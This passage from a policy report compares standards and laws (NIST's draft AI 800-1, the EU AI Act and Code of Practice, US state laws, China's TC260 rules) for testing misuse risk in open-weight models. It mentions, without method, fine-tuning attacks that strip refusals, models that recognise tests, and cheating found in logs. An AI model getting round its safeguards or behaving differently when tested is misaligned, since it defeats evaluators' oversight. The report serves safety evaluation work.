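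A developer that took all this seriously would run a tampering test and release the model in stages. But the draft sets no minimum budget for fine-tuning, no number of attempts and no limit on acceptable risk. A developer could fine-tune its model once on a few hundred examples, get a poor result and fairly say it had followed the guidance, just as OpenAI could after its much more thorough work on gpt-oss.

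### The appendix on evaluation methods

Another appendix sorts tests by five characteristics: the setting, the grading method, whether the model works alone or with a person, what conclusions the result can support, and how closely the task resembles real misuse. In ExploitBench, a model works alone in a computer environment that checks whether the exploit has the intended effect. The laboratory trial with 153 novices tested people working with models in a physical setting, using a safe substitute for the harmful task. Sorting tests this way makes it harder to misuse a score from one as evidence about what the other was designed to measure.

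The draft also suggests that evaluators start with cheap tests that might show a model lacks a dangerous ability, then run more precise, more expensive ones if the first results are unclear or worrying. Its reasoning is that a model that fails at something much easier than the harmful task will probably fail at the harmful task too.

This saves money, but a faulty set-up can make a capable model fail the cheap test, as happened in Japan's first run of GLM-5.3. A low score should therefore count only after someone has read the logs and tried some fine-tuning.

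### What commenters wanted changed

More than 70 experts commented on the first draft, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. NIST responded by putting more weight on marginal risk, adding guidance for companies other than developers, and changing the text so that developers of open models could apply it in proportion to their risk. The AI Alliance, which had argued for proportionate safeguards, later said that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations.

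The second draft responded less fully to TechFreedom's complaint that the first draft discussed the benefits of open weights only in a footnote. It recommends considering the costs and benefits of safeguards, and accepts that larger expected benefits can change how much risk a developer tolerates. But it offers no method for weighing the benefits of publishing a model against the risks.

In its *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, asked for a way to report misuse after release and for attention to misuse that spreads through networks of AI agents. The second draft includes a practice on reporting incidents, but none of its 20 practices deals specifically with networks of agents. This gap matters more now that one person can supervise several hacking agents.

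Schuett and colleagues at GovAI had proposed firmer rules, with capability thresholds and red lines, but the second draft lets each developer apply its own "risk tolerances". This is a serious weakness for open weights, because a company that publishes them permanently accepts the risk for everyone else as well as itself.

### Why the draft has stalled

Comments closed on 15 March 2025, and NIST does not seem to have published a final version. Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* lists the status since then as "processing consultation".

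Politics is a likely reason the draft remains unfinished. NIST released it five days before President Trump took office, and it drew partly on President Biden's executive order on AI. Trump revoked that order on his first day, as Lewis Brisbois' *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity* notes. The draft also cites an act of Congress, the National AI Initiative Act, so CAISI could still finish it. The draft would need a new definition of the models it covers, because the present one comes from the revoked order.

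### Europe's rules

European law goes further than NIST's guidance because it creates duties that a regulator can enforce. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models became enforceable on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). They also apply to foreign developers that place a model on the EU market.

The Act exempts free and open-source models from some documentation duties, but not if they pose "systemic risk", meaning risk on a scale that could affect the EU as a whole. Developers of those models must test them, reduce the risk, report serious incidents and protect the model from attack.

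The law presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. Large open-weight models can fall below that line because many use only a fraction of their weights for each token. Suppose a model has 750 billion weights, uses 40 billion of them for each token, and trains on 30 trillion tokens:

6 × 40 billion × 30 trillion = 7.2 × 10²⁴ operations.

The presumption would not apply to this model, even if it could write exploits as well as GLM-5.3. The European Commission can still designate it on other grounds, including its capabilities, so a reliable capability test may matter more than a count of operations.

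The Code of Practice explains how developers can meet their duties, and its Safety and Security chapter covers models with systemic risk. Developers who sign must write a safety framework, assess a model before putting it on the market and normally involve independent evaluators. Their tests should try as hard to bring out the model's abilities as realistic attackers could. Their safeguards should withstand pressure such as fine-tuning attacks, given how they plan to release the model.

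No published defence has met that last condition against a full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. For a very capable open-weight model, the honest way to follow the Code is therefore to show that it stays below the dangerous level even after fine-tuning. A developer that can't show this has little reason to rely on the model's refusals instead.

Under the Code's rule on theft, developers must protect a model's weights only until they publish them, and a model is exempt if it is less capable than one anybody can already download. This threshold rises whenever a developer releases a more capable open-weight model. When Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, it reduced the protection that developers of weaker unreleased models had to provide.

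Someone inside the company also needs the authority to stop a release. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains the four roles that developers must assign: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the system works. Developers must give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power. For open weights, the person who can delay publication should not have a bonus that depends on the launch date.

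### The American early-access framework

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, set up a voluntary scheme for testing models before release. The National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified benchmarking process to decide which models have advanced enough cyber abilities to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before they share a covered model with other trusted partners. The order states that this part of it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

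Dahlkamp and colleagues reported that the scheme would exempt open-weight models, but that may be out of date. Eight days later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) relayed a WIRED report that the administration was preparing to include open-weight models once they reached frontier-level capabilities. Conner noted that the text needed to settle the question was still unpublished in October.

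Thirty days of early access would have been long enough for CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3, but not for Japan's. The order also covers only cyber abilities, so a model could pass without anyone testing its abilities in biology.

Secret thresholds cannot become a public standard, because small developers cannot test their models against limits they have not seen and outside researchers cannot check whether those limits make sense. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House previewed its AI review framework with selected companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 organisations from the left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the government to publish it. The administration could publish the framework and still keep the test questions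 classified.

### State laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the clearest American example of a law that gives standards a role. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and explain how the framework incorporates national and international standards and industry best practice. If CAISI finished AI 800-1, these companies would have to address it, though the law would not require them to follow every recommendation.

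SB 53 also sets a baseline, which is a world without foundation models. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer therefore cannot avoid the definition by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same dangerous answer.

California's law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. The hypothetical model in the European example used about one-fourteenth of that computation, so the law would not cover it. The strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, and some of those companies may also fall below the revenue threshold.

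New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 with the same revenue limit. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that companies will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) reports that Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028. Without a shared standard, auditors may only be able to check whether a company kept promises it wrote itself.

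### China's rules

China's binding rules concentrate on companies that offer AI services to the public. In February 2024 the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued TC260-003, a technical document with unusually exact tests. A provider needs at least 500 questions that its model should refuse and must show that the model refuses at least 95% of them. It also needs another 500 questions to check that the model doesn't refuse too much. The document later became the basis of a national standard.

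These numbers make the rule easy to check, but they measure an open-weight model before anyone has tampered with it, which is the wrong version to test. A model could refuse 95% of the questions as released and almost none after an hour of tampering. The questions also mostly cover illegal content, discrimination and similar harms, so they are a poor test of whether a model can break into a network.

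TC260's broader *AI Safety Governance Framework* is voluntary. Its second version, from September 2025, covers misuse for weapons and cyberattacks, and the way flaws in open-source models can spread to products built on them. The framework by Tse and colleagues, which has contributors from Z.ai, is more specific about testing what a well-resourced user could get from the weights. If Z.ai made that test a condition of release, this would do more to reduce the risk from GLM-5.4 or its equivalent than any of the American state laws.

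### Duties that assume control

Many of these texts include duties that a developer can carry out only while it controls the model.

| Text | Duty that assumes control | What remains possible after publication |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-1 | Roll a model back or withdraw it after misuse | Ask hosting companies to act against harmful versions |
| EU AI Act and Code | Restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Remove official copies and stop serving the model |
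| EU Code | Monitor the model after release | Study public versions, outside research and reported attacks |
| California and New York laws | Report critical safety incidents | Report those the developer hears about |
| Chinese service rules | Check and filter what users receive | Apply the rules to each company that runs a service |

The American early-access scheme is not in the table because its main step comes before release. NIST AI 800-1 at least acknowledges these limits. The European power to recall a model is more misleading, because a recall cannot remove copies that users have already downloaded.

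Legislators could deal with this by making some duties apply earlier. Where the law requires a closed-weight developer to monitor misuse, it could instead require an open-weight developer to complete a tampering test before publication and name the hosting companies that have agreed to report abuse. A 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents should start when the developer learns of the incident, and the developer should have a public address where victims and researchers can report one.

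### The international bodies

ISO and IEC, which write international standards, have a joint committee on AI called SC 42. National bodies, including those of China and the United States, vote on its drafts. Its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how an organisation manages AI, including who is responsible, how it assesses risk and how it corrects mistakes. The standard contains no test for writing exploits or helping with pathogens, so a certified company can still release a dangerous model. Lane quotes NIST's finding that relatively few of SC 42's projects have focused on measurement.

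JTC 21, a joint committee of the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, writes the technical standards for the EU's AI Act. Companies that follow an officially recognised European standard are presumed to comply with the parts of the law it covers. JTC 21 has concentrated on high-risk uses such as hiring and medical products. For general-purpose models, companies can rely on the Code of Practice until such a standard exists.

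The government testing bodies can move faster because they don't need a formal vote. In February 2026, the ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published a list of agreed practices and open questions on automated tests. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says the list came from a meeting with industry in San Diego two months earlier and reflects much of CAISI's work, including its draft on benchmarks. The network's July guide turned this kind of agreement into more detailed advice.

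Publishing the open questions beside the agreed practices is useful because it discourages regulators from treating an unsettled method as settled. However, the list covers only automated evaluation, so it doesn't establish an agreed way to run a tampering test or an uplift study. China is also not a member of the network. The network can agree on how to test Chinese models, but Chinese developers would be more likely to use a method before release if they had helped write it, and SC 42 is the more obvious place to write one.

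### Whether standards come too early

One objection to writing standards now is that they could preserve weak methods, because models and attacks can change within months. A standard that took three years to write could require tests that every new model passes, or attacks that nobody uses any more. Developers would also train their models to do well on whichever benchmark the standard named.

The other main objection is cost. The smaller assessment priced earlier, at $737,000, would cost a company with $500 million in annual revenue 0.15% of that revenue, but it would cost a company with $10 million 7.4%. Large companies also have the staff to attend committee meetings, where they can press for rules that suit them. Lane adds that governments can use technical standards to keep out foreign products, which is a fair concern when American officials write tests for Chinese models.

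Without standards, though, decision-makers can't compare results. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* found that developers' biological tests are hard to compare because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. The three ExploitBench scores for GLM-5.2 show the same problem in cybersecurity. The lack of standards can also favour large firms, which can afford to produce their own evidence and whose reputations lead people to trust it.

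Most of the risk that a standard will lock in weak methods comes from putting everything in one document. A standard could have a stable core that sets out what evaluators must test and disclose, and a separate annex that lists current benchmarks, attacks and budgets. The annex would expire after, say, six months unless the standards body renewed it. Evaluators would keep running a few old tests alongside the new ones so that readers could see how results change over time.

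The cost of testing should depend more on a model's ability than on its developer's size. Every developer could run a cheap screening test, and only models close to or above the best existing open-weight model would need the full assessment. A small company with a very capable model would still face a large bill, which public funds could help to pay. Exempting the company would make little sense, because its model's weights can do as much harm as a large company's.

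Nobody can yet show that AI standards achieve their aims. Lane points out that there is no shared method for measuring their effect on innovation and trust. NIST could start small by giving several teams the same open-weight model, having half of them follow the standard, and comparing how much scores vary within each group. If the standard doesn't bring scores closer together, it needs rewriting before it becomes law.

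### What is ready now

The definition that Lane uses comes with a note that standards should rest on the "consolidated results of science, technology, and experience". For a testing practice, that should mean that independent teams can carry it out, that they know its common errors and that following it makes results more informative. Several practices already qualify:

- **Identifying the model.** Evaluators can record a digital fingerprint of the weights, the numerical precision and all the settings. This costs almost nothing and would have made the ExploitBench discrepancies much easier to explain.
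- **Reporting attempts and uncertainty.** The statistics are old and well understood, so a standard could adopt those lines of the reporting sheet as they stand.
- **Checking the logs.** Reviews have already caught cheating, leaked answers and the faulty settings in Japan's first test.
- **Testing with refusals removed.** The methods are cheap and public, and attackers use them. A standard can require the result without prescribing one method.
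- **Trying several tampering attacks within a stated budget.** The result won't prove that a model is safe, but it will show what a known amount of effort can achieve.
- **Testing before publication.** Nobody needs more research to know that a result arrives too late to stop a release if the weights are already public.

A standard could present most of these as requirements for honest reporting, without saying which models are safe enough to release. Buyers could ask for them straight away. A hospital group or a hosting company, for example, could refuse to use a new open-weight model until its developer publishes a completed reporting sheet. That would give Chinese developers that want foreign customers a reason to publish one, whatever American law requires.

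### What needs research first

Other practices would give a false sense of precision if a standards body fixed them now.

- **Ratings for tamper resistance.** Researchers first need to show that a rating from one set of attacks predicts how a model withstands attacks that its developer has not seen.
- **Danger thresholds based on benchmark scores.** Nobody knows which score on a biology test means that a novice could succeed in a laboratory. Cyber thresholds are closer, because a simulated network can record a complete attack, but researchers still need to compare simulated networks with defended real ones.
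- **The size of the safety margin.** GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 provide one measurement of how much further training can add to the same base model. A general rule needs many such pairs, from different developers and in different fields.
- **Detecting models that recognise a test.** The methods are still experimental, so evaluators can report what they find, but a pass mark would be meaningless.
- **Filtered training data as proof of safety.** It worked well in small models and much less clearly in gpt-oss. Researchers need to repeat the experiment with models large enough to work out missing facts for themselves.

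Until that research exists, a standard can require developers to explain the threshold and safety margin they chose and to publish the evidence for both. Regulators may still have to set a provisional limit for a severe risk before the science is settled. They should label it as a judgement, give it a review date and state which new results would change it.
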